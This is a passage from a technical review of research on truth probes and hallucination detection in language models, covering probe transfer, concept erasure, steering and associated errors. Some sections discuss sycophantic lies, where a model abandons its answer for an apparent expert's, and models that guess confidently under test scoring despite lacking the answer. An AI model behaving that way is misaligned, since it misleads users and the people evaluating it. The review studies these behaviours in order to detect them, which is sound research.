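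In their models, the disturbance arose mainly in the later layers, and the judgement could be read from earlier ones. Poulis and colleagues found the opposite order for negated statements, where the problem appeared in early layers and then disappeared. The two findings are compatible because a model needs some layers to work out whether "Paris is not in France" is true, and later ones to turn its judgement into the word that the instruction requires. A truth probe is therefore likely to be most reliable between these two stages, at a depth that depends on the task.

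### What a direction adds

A direction meets the five conditions much better than any individual neuron in the earlier searches. It can separate simple true and false statements almost perfectly, including negated ones if researchers choose the right layer. Shifting a model's activations along the direction can also reverse its answer about whether a statement is true. Neither result requires any single unit to separate truth from falsehood.

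The evidence that these directions are necessary is weaker. Marks and Tegmark, and Jang and colleagues, added directions to hidden states, but they didn't remove one to see whether the model could still judge truth. Bürger and colleagues removed both of their directions, but only from the data they gave to a probe, not from the running model. A new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so evidently some information specific to that topic lay outside the two directions.

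These experiments also didn't measure how evenly a direction is spread across its coordinates. A probe with 4,096 weights could rely on only a few of them. But since the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, there is little reason to expect a truth direction to line up with one of them, and a probe that reads many coordinates together can work without that alignment.

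## One truth direction or several

Most experiments on truth directions use short statements of fact. Language models also solve equations, judge the tone of reviews and answer questions about novels, and they make different kinds of mistakes in each task. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction marks all of these mistakes.

A model may have one general truth direction, which a probe trained on any one task will at least approximate, or a separate direction for each kind of task. If there is only one direction, a probe trained on capitals should also work on arithmetic, and removing the direction should destroy the distinction between true and false statements on every task. If the directions are separate, a probe should fail outside its own task, and removing one direction should leave the others intact.

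Results on simple statements tend to favour a single truth direction. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to translations. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on equations with one operation, and its average AUROC on statements about cities was 0.96 at layer 25. The evidence for separate directions comes mainly from answers that models generate, so the two sides have partly studied different things.

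### Probes that fail outside their task

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues had four models answer questions in their own words on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. They located the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut, and trained probes on the hidden states there to predict whether the answer was correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics.

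Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. They replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, to allow for signals that reverse, so it means little that most results were above 0.5. A more useful baseline is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, a confidence measure that requires no training. Transferred probes rarely beat it, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. They conclude that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

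That conclusion goes further than the results support. A trivia probe may respond to how familiar a name is, and a mathematics probe to how hard the problem is. If so, they would fail to transfer because they track different substitutes for truth. A probe that performs as well as the logit measure also doesn't necessarily contain the same information. Even within one task, the signal may have more than one source. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes between a signal that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that depends on the answer alone.

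*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on seven datasets and three models. Probes transferred fairly well among three sets of factual questions, but poorly between those and biology questions or mathematical word problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair for two factual datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a similarity above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better (r = 0.59), though similarity explained only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

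"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for directions with a cosine of 0.5, which are 60° apart. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Azizian and his co-authors also trained sparse probes, and most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates. But the searches for H-neurons showed that two sparse probes trained on different samples of the same task might also share few coordinates.

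Training on more tasks didn't solve the transfer problem. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes matched that probe. Azizian and colleagues wanted a detector that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. With the most cautious calibration, it accepted only 9% of them on average, but it also accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

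A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the task-specific probes. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that the different geometries of truth are "irreconcilable".

### A general probe can be a sum of special ones

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model represents true statements about geography at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), but true statements about arithmetic at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The two truth directions are perpendicular, so a probe for one subject gives every statement in the other a score of 0. But a probe with weights (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. It works on both subjects even though the model represents truth differently in each.

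Adding together probes for different subjects also adds noise. Suppose the averages for true and false statements are 4 apart on the relevant coordinate, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe for one subject then has an AUROC of 0.998. The sum of two subjects' probes also picks up noise from the irrelevant coordinate, which lowers its AUROC to 0.977. With seven subjects it would be 0.86. Azizian and his co-authors found that adding up their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything, as we would expect if the general probe were a sum.

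A probe that works on every task shows that one direction is enough to read truth from all of them, but it doesn't establish that the model has a general representation of truth.

A linear probe that combines several directions still reads only one, because a weighted sum of directions is itself a direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) overlooks this when comparing two ways of reading truth from a small Qwen model. One used the main direction of the differences between matched true and false sentences, and the other was an ordinary linear probe. On a mixture of two datasets, the first had an AUROC of 0.638 and the second 0.841. The paper attributes the gap to the probe's freedom to combine several directions, but both methods used a single direction, and the first method's was poorly chosen.

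### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model contains some directions that represent every kind of truth, some that represent only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind of statement may use a mixture of these directions, so its failure on other kinds doesn't mean that no general direction exists.

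To test this, they collected statements of five kinds.

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

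The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the first four kinds, the researchers prompted it to state a fact and then inserted the statement as its reply, so the model processed the statement as its own output without having generated it.

They also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user with impressive qualifications had proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the honest counterpart, the same user proposed the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, but it changed its answer only in the first.

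For the expectation-inverted set, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then inserted true and false statements. Since the user expects falsehoods, they count the *true* statements as lies. A probe that tracked only factual truth should rank this set backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked compliance with the request should score near 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
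|---|---|---|
| Each set | The same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | The two sets of lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth but not between these and the two sets of lies. However, a single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. These results suggest that one direction can serve all of these tasks, but that not every probe will find it.

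The training labels help explain the AUROC of 0.28, since a probe trained to treat true statements as lies will tend to rank other true statements low. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, which suggests that the expectation-inverted set shares some of its truth signal with the others. The joint probe had to score true statements as honest in most sets and as dishonest in the expectation-inverted set, so it can't be detecting factual truth alone.

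The sycophantic set has a different problem. The model may sometimes have changed its estimate after hearing from an apparent expert, in which case its new answer wasn't a lie and a truth probe shouldn't flag it. The model switched less often when it was more confident, as we would expect if it was being persuaded. Results were similar when the test used only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but the expert could have persuaded it to abandon correct answers too. A probe trained on this set may detect only that the user disagreed with the model.

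### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues also questioned using ordinary cosine similarity to compare probes. Cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, although hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions barely affect its scores but can dominate the cosine.

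They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, the weighted cosine is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' weighted cosine is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98. The perpendicular probes give almost the same scores because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which hardly varies.

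The weighted cosine almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is a strong reason to distrust arguments that infer separate notions of truth from perpendicular probes. But it explains little about why probes transfer, because the weighted cosine is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe already sorts those statements almost perfectly, any probe with closely matching scores must sort them well too.

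The same doubt applies to *Correctness Is a Direction*, by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026). They calculated one direction each for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, using the average difference between right and wrong answers. In two small models, the ordinary cosines between these directions were all below 0.15 in absolute value. They concluded that the models keep separate subspaces for different notions of correctness. But the TruthfulQA direction may not represent correctness at all. Choosing answers with it was correct 72% to 81% of the time, and simple rules that ignored the questions did about as well on an older version of that test.

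### Erasing one direction at a time

Concept erasure removes information about a property from hidden states so that researchers can see what remains. Ying and colleagues used it to look for general and specific directions separately. Their first method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on all the domains together, and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along v, giving h′ = h − (h · v)v.
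3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
4. After removing the general directions, and others shared by groups of domains, repeat the procedure for each domain separately.

The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and up to 100% accurate on other sets, and the next four also worked across domains. The directions from step 4 were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. The model's hidden states therefore contain some information about truth that is useful only within one domain.

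This is also some evidence that the general directions are more than sums. In the example with geography and arithmetic, removing the direction (1, 1) leaves true geography statements at (0.5, −0.5) and true arithmetic statements at (−0.5, 0.5). Any direction that then ranks true geography statements above false ones must rank arithmetic backwards, so a second general probe would fail, but the actual second probe worked. However, each domain could have several directions of its own, which would allow several different sums. The subtraction can also leave part of the signal behind, and Ying et al. acknowledge that it is not an ideal erasure method.

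The second method, LEACE, makes the average hidden states of true and false statements identical while changing the hidden states as little as possible, so a linear probe has nothing to learn from. The researchers applied it to one kind of truth at a time and retrained their probes. Probes for that kind fell to chance, but probes for the other kinds still classified their own statements almost perfectly. This is hard to reconcile with a single truth direction, since erasing it for one kind should have erased it for all of them.

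Some probes still worked on certain of the remaining kinds of truth but failed on others, which suggests that some directions are shared by several kinds but not by all. The researchers also estimated how much of the signal each group of domains shares, and groups of three to six shared the most. Their method penalised each shared subspace only once, however many domains used it, so it may have understated how much of the signal is specific to one domain.

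### Encoded but perhaps not used

These erasure experiments changed recorded hidden states, so they can't show which directions the model uses. To find out, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

D = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

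Steering along domain-specific directions increased D by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the right answer started out four times as probable as the wrong one, the increase would make it about 4.2 times as probable, and the reduction about 3.7 times. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor.

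Neither effect was large enough to change many answers, and both were smallest where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. Steering along random directions of the same length would help show whether effects this small have anything to do with truth. The test may also have understated the general direction's effect, because it contained only factual questions, while the data used to find the direction included sycophantic answers. A direction specific to sycophancy reduced D even more.

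If the result is right, though, the model encodes a general truth direction without using it. Ying and colleagues define truth directions only by what a probe can read, so by their standard the model represents truth in general. It does not under a stricter definition, which requires the model's output to depend on whether a statement is true.

The stricter definition seems better. If a company keeps separate accounts for each of its shops, an auditor could add them up to find the total profit, but that total plays no part in the company's decisions if nobody there ever calculates it. A general probe may likewise compute a sum that the model never computes. The probe could still be useful for monitoring, which only requires reading the information.

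One steering experiment can't settle whether the model uses the general direction, because the model might use it in other tasks or at other layers. A better test would remove the general direction while the model judges statements of all five kinds, and check whether its judgements get worse on every kind. If they did, the general direction would be something the model uses, and not only a sum the auditor calculates.

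### Chat training changes the geometry

Truth directions also depend on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were made from. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, compared with 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

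Chat models are known to be more sycophantic than base models, and the researchers suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why. But the change could equally be a side effect of the same training, since they didn't test whether reversing the change would make a model less sycophantic. The number of tasks that a truth direction covers can still change after a model has learned its facts. This is a problem for either view if it treats the number of truth directions as a permanent feature of the model.

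### Rewording the statements

Both views assume that hidden states still separate true from false when the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models and four datasets. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged the clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. To estimate how unlike the training text each version was, they used perplexity,

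PPL = exp(−average log probability per token).

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

Unlike most studies of transfer, this one trained new probes on each altered version. A poor result therefore means that even probes trained on the altered statements couldn't separate true from false, not just that a probe trained on the original statements failed to transfer. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The same trend appeared across the datasets and model families, though it was very slight in one Gemma model. Translating the statements reduced probe performance more than their perplexity would suggest.

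The retrained nonlinear probes performed no worse on negated sentences. This supports the idea that earlier probes failed on these sentences because they had learned the wrong direction, not because the information was missing.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is tied to the form of the text they learned from. That would cast doubt on any claim that a truth direction tracks facts independently of their wording, whether there is one direction or several. But some of the changes made to the statements may have made them hard to understand. A misspelled city name may no longer be recognisable, and stray punctuation can change the final token, which is where the probes read the hidden state. The models also became less accurate at labelling the statements true or false, so the probes may have failed partly because the models could no longer distinguish true statements from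 false ones.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a larger drop. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one copy on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' hidden states with AUROCs of at least 0.9997, but on paraphrased questions the AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

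The probes were separating two versions of a model, so this result is not evidence of a truth direction breaking down. In a control experiment, probes also separated two copies trained on unrelated data, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, so any extra training seems to leave a detectable trace. Zolfaghari found that this trace pointed in a largely different direction from the one associated with wrong answers, but couldn't rule out that it contributed to the near-perfect scores.

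The drop is also hard to interpret. The same probes had transferred well to new subjects in most of the models, so it is odd that they failed on paraphrases. The copies used for the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment, because Zolfaghari had lost access to the original computing environment. A steering test was also inconclusive, since interventions strong enough to have an effect often made the models repeat themselves. The experiment is a good reason to check near-perfect probes against a control, but it isn't evidence for either one truth direction or several.

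## Fabrications whose internal states resemble those of facts

Any truth probe needs true and false outputs to have different hidden states. Whether a fabrication's hidden states differ from a fact's seems to depend on how the model produced the fabrication. A probe can usually detect a guess about a subject the model has nothing stored about, but it does much worse when the model retrieves a strong but misleading association, because the model is then doing almost the same thing as when it recalls a fact.

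### One association, two answers

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the problem with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". It can use the same association to produce the false claim that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. The paper counts the first answer as correct, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so the example works if "taught law" replaces "studied".

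A model with no stored information about someone called Brenda Johnston may still generate the claim that she was born in Portland, because the sentence needs a city. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination, a wrong answer that doesn't draw on anything stored about the subject. The false claim that Obama was born in Chicago is an associated hallucination, because it draws on stored information about him. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect recall, so a probe should detect unassociated hallucinations but have trouble with associated ones. This would also explain why most of the H-neuron probes did well on invented entities, about which a model can't have stored anything.

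### Sorting errors by blocking attention

To test this, Cheang and colleagues turned facts from the database Wikidata into prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama-3-8B completed 12,293 of these prompts, generating the most probable token at each step.

To answer from memory, the model has to carry information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, which it does through attention. The researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If P is the original distribution, Q the distribution with attention blocked, and M the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

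JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.28. If it changes them from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.01.

Cheang and colleagues classed wrong answers as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The last two columns of the table show the mix of answers for people in the least and most popular thirds, ranked by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages.

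| Category | Answers | Share of all answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 28.5% | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 11.4% | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 60.0% | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors but 29% of errors about the most popular people. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, such errors will be more common in practice than in this dataset.

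### How similar the hidden states are

The hidden states for the person's name had about the same length before associated errors as before correct answers. Before unassociated errors, they were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. Cheang and colleagues also compared hidden states at the end of the prompt. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity within each group was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, and about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The states before unassociated errors were more alike, presumably because the prompts share their wording and little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt. But these figures only compare states within a group, so they don't show whether the states for associated errors overlap with those for facts.

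The silhouette score addresses that question. For each hidden state, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to other states in the same group and b the average distance to states in the other group. The average score was 0.397 for unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated errors and facts strongly overlap.

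A truth direction can exist even when a silhouette near zero rules out separate clusters. In the earlier example, a truth signal was spread over 4,096 noisy coordinates. Two states from the same group are about 90.51 apart and two from different groups about 90.60 apart, so the silhouette is only 0.001, yet a probe along the right direction has an AUROC of 0.998. The performance of trained probes is therefore much better evidence of whether a truth direction exists.

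### Detection and refusal

For each type of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B, along with three measures that don't use its hidden states or attention.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
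| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to detect errors reliably. With a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. At those rates, it would flag about 8 of the 14 associated errors and 17 of the 52 correct answers among 100 answers about the most popular people. A similar probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and flagged fewer than 8% of correct answers.

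Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. They trained one copy to refuse 1,000 questions that led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It refused questions it had answered correctly about as often (29.5%). Another copy, trained to refuse questions that led to associated errors, refused only 33% of new ones.

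The researchers think the figure is low because the hidden states behind associated errors vary too much to give the model a common pattern to learn. The training was also light, with one pass through 2,000 examples that updated only a small set of added weights. Longer training might have worked better.

### Whether the categories prejudge the result

This argument is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues define associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, then report that these errors depend on that attention much as facts do, a result they acknowledge is expected. As independent support, they point out that corrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token also has a large effect on both facts and associated errors. But the name's hidden states can influence the answer only through attention, so the effect of corrupting them isn't really independent evidence.

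The definition also tends to select confident errors. A distribution that gives most of its probability to a few names can change a lot when the model loses access to the subject, while one already spread over many names can change less. It is therefore unsurprising that the probability of the answer did not separate associated errors from facts.

A model can also rely on someone's name without having stored anything about them. For example, it might guess that Brenda Johnston's father was called Johnston, and blocking attention to her name would change that guess. However, only 1% of answers about the least popular people were associated errors, so such guesses seldom passed the cut-off.

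Despite the circularity, the categories are a useful control because they isolate errors in which the model relies on the subject about as strongly as it does for facts. On those errors, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.69, so much of its success on other errors must come from detecting weak recall. This supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

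It doesn't show that they reflect nothing else. The 95% confidence interval for the associated errors was 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. But part of that signal may be unrelated to truth. The associated errors all had a divergence above the average for correct answers, so a probe could beat chance by detecting unusually strong reliance on the name. Matching each error with a correct answer of similar divergence and confidence would test this.

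However, a different probe might have found more. This one used only the last layer, although truth directions are often clearest in the middle layers. It also appears to have been applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced an answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed the answer itself. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* reports that models tend to encode truthfulness through the link between question and answer when they have the relevant knowledge, and through the answer alone when they don't. A probe at the end of the prompt can't detect a signal that arises from the answer.

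### Errors made from familiar material

A similar contrast appears when a model works from a supplied text. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tested a detector on RAGTruth, a dataset that distinguishes statements with no basis in the text from statements that contradict it. The detector found 75.8% of the obvious baseless errors and 82.9% of the subtle ones, but only 15.8% of the obvious contradictions and 18.3% of the subtle ones. The paper suggests that baseless errors are easier to detect because they contain information absent from the text. A contradiction can use the same people, places and dates as the text and misstate only the relation between them, as with Obama and Chicago.

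Models also make errors about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose between two candidate answers. Two separate questions checked whether it knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. One version of Claude answered both correctly for 76% of the items, yet chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors, while at most 5.5% came from knowing neither fact.

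*HACK* (2025) puts confident errors of this kind in a separate category, "certainty misalignment", in which a model has the right information but contradicts it. Whether the model has the right information also matters for associated errors. If Llama has stored both Honolulu as Obama's birthplace and a general link between Obama and Chicago, its hidden states might contain signs of the conflict. If it has stored only the link with Chicago, it has no right answer that the error could conflict with. Cheang and colleagues didn't separate these cases.

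Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that could help tell whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the relevant knowledge. They reword the question and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version leads to the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. The test can't prove that the knowledge is missing, because another rewording might still lead to the right answer.

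Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged answers such as "I don't know" more often than confident errors, and confabulations were especially hard to detect. The model's internal signals revealed more about confabulations than its output did. These findings are compatible with the results for Llama, because a confabulation may be an associated error or a guess about an unfamiliar subject.

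### Correctness and the decision to refuse

A probe that reads the end of a prompt may also learn which questions are hard. For instance, a model whose training data end in 2024 will probably fail on a question about a 2025 event. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question's wording, length, year, topic and expected difficulty. The 784 questions included obscure ones about earlier events, so that wrong answers wouldn't be limited to recent events.

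For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden state added little. The probe beat the best question-based classifier at predicting whether an answer would be correct by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and 3.0 on questions about events before the cutoff. On the obscure questions, it was 2.5 points worse. Kazei considers all three differences within the variation between test samples.

Other models can give a different result. On balanced samples from two larger question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. With refusals excluded, Llama's gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests the cause may be Llama's later training, in which its developers taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently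 but wrongly. But the two families differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied this training while keeping the rest of the model the same.

Probes were better at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, beating the question-based classifiers by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. This is easier to explain, because refusing is the model's own behavior. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the last hidden state before the answer had to contain the information that produced "As". Nothing similar requires a hidden state to contain information about whether an answer is true.

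Kazei used a steering experiment to separate refusal from knowledge, pushing Qwen's hidden state once, at the end of the prompt, along the direction associated with refusal. The table gives results for three groups of 30 questions, with the size of the push measured relative to the average length of the hidden state.

| Original response | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 towards refusal | 97% began like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one |
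| Refusal | 1.2 away from refusal | 77% became wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 1.2 away from refusal | 93% stayed correct |

Pushing Qwen towards refusal usually changed its opening words, but it often went on to answer anyway. Starting the response with those words, without changing any hidden states, led to about the same share of refusals. When Kazei pushed Qwen away from refusal, it mostly invented answers instead of giving correct ones that refusal had blocked. The direction evidently affects whether Qwen begins to refuse without changing whether it knows the answer.

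Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features for one that marks fabrications. The features most active before wrong answers were related to topic, phrasing and format. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states, so it could have missed a feature that marks fabrications. But the result fits the view that when Qwen lacks a fact, it fabricates by producing an answer in the usual way, without entering a special state.

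### Known and unknown facts

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report much clearer results for a different distinction. They collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, wrote a question about each in Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers per question from each of five models. They classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, unknown if fewer than 25% were, and weak otherwise.

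In three of the models, linear probes trained on the hidden state just before the answer distinguished known facts from facts that the model never answered correctly. Their AUROCs were 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and popularity at most 0.60, so the hidden states contained information that these clues didn't provide. The AUROC was lower for the larger models, but three models from two families are weak evidence of a trend.

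These probes detect whether a model has learned a fact, so they can't tell whether a particular answer is true. Suppose a model gives the right date six times out of eight and a wrong date twice. The fact counts as learned, and the hidden state before the answer is the same each time, so a probe that reads this state must give all eight answers the same score. To tell the right answers from the wrong ones, it would have to read a state from after the model has begun to answer.

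The comparison was also easier than detection in actual use, because it left out facts that the models sometimes got right. Some of the success may come from predicting refusals. Llama-3.1-8B expressed uncertainty about 51.5% of the unknown facts when asked in Arabic, but only 5.0% in English.

Aijaz and colleagues also measured how much two models' gaps in knowledge overlap. They divided the number of facts unknown to both models by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this ratio was between 0.75 and 0.91, compared with 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. The overlap in unknown facts is high partly because each model failed to learn 67% to 93% of the facts in each language, but it was larger than chance would produce for every pair of models. A probe for unknown facts may therefore rely partly on features that make a fact obscure to language models in general.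 Researchers could check this by testing whether a probe on one model's hidden states predicts that model's gaps better than it predicts another model's.

### Why errors in judging lead to errors in writing

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities don't separate valid answers from errors will also produce errors. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of outputs in each. Suppose we use the model as a judge that accepts any output to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. We test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid outputs drawn from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. If it misjudges a share err_judge of the mixture, the model's own error rate satisfies

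err ≥ 2 err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the outputs the judge accepts and the probability the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on text prediction tends to keep δ small.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors by the model. If the judge accepts 10% of the possible errors, each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces them more than 10% of the time. If the judge rejects valid outputs that make up 10% of the training distribution, a well-calibrated model assigns about 10% of its probability to outputs below the cut-off. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake affects only half of the judge's test.

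Suppose that a model has to give the birthdays of 100 people. It has learned 80 of them, and for each of the other 20 it gives all 365 dates the same probability. The cut-off is 1/364, so the judge accepts the 80 dates that the model has learned and rejects everything else. It misjudges 20% of the valid dates and none of the errors, or 10% of the mixture. With δ = 0, the inequality gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 1/364 = 0.197.

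The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199, just above the bound.

Kalai and colleagues also relate the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much the training text leaves out.

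The judge in this theorem uses the model's output probabilities, not a probe on its hidden states. The theorem also holds in only one direction, since a model can make errors even if something inside it distinguishes them from facts. In the example, the model has no information for picking the right birthday for 20 of the people. But a probe might detect that the model has no date stored for them, and a detector that flagged every date the model gave for these people would be right 364 times out of 365. This is like detecting unassociated errors. If the model had learned a wrong date and gave it a high probability, the judge would accept that date as it would a fact.

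A model could also avoid errors by saying "I don't know", and the bound doesn't rule out training it to do so later. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. Under the usual scoring, a model may keep guessing even if its hidden states indicate that it lacks the answer.

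### Detection without labelled falsehoods

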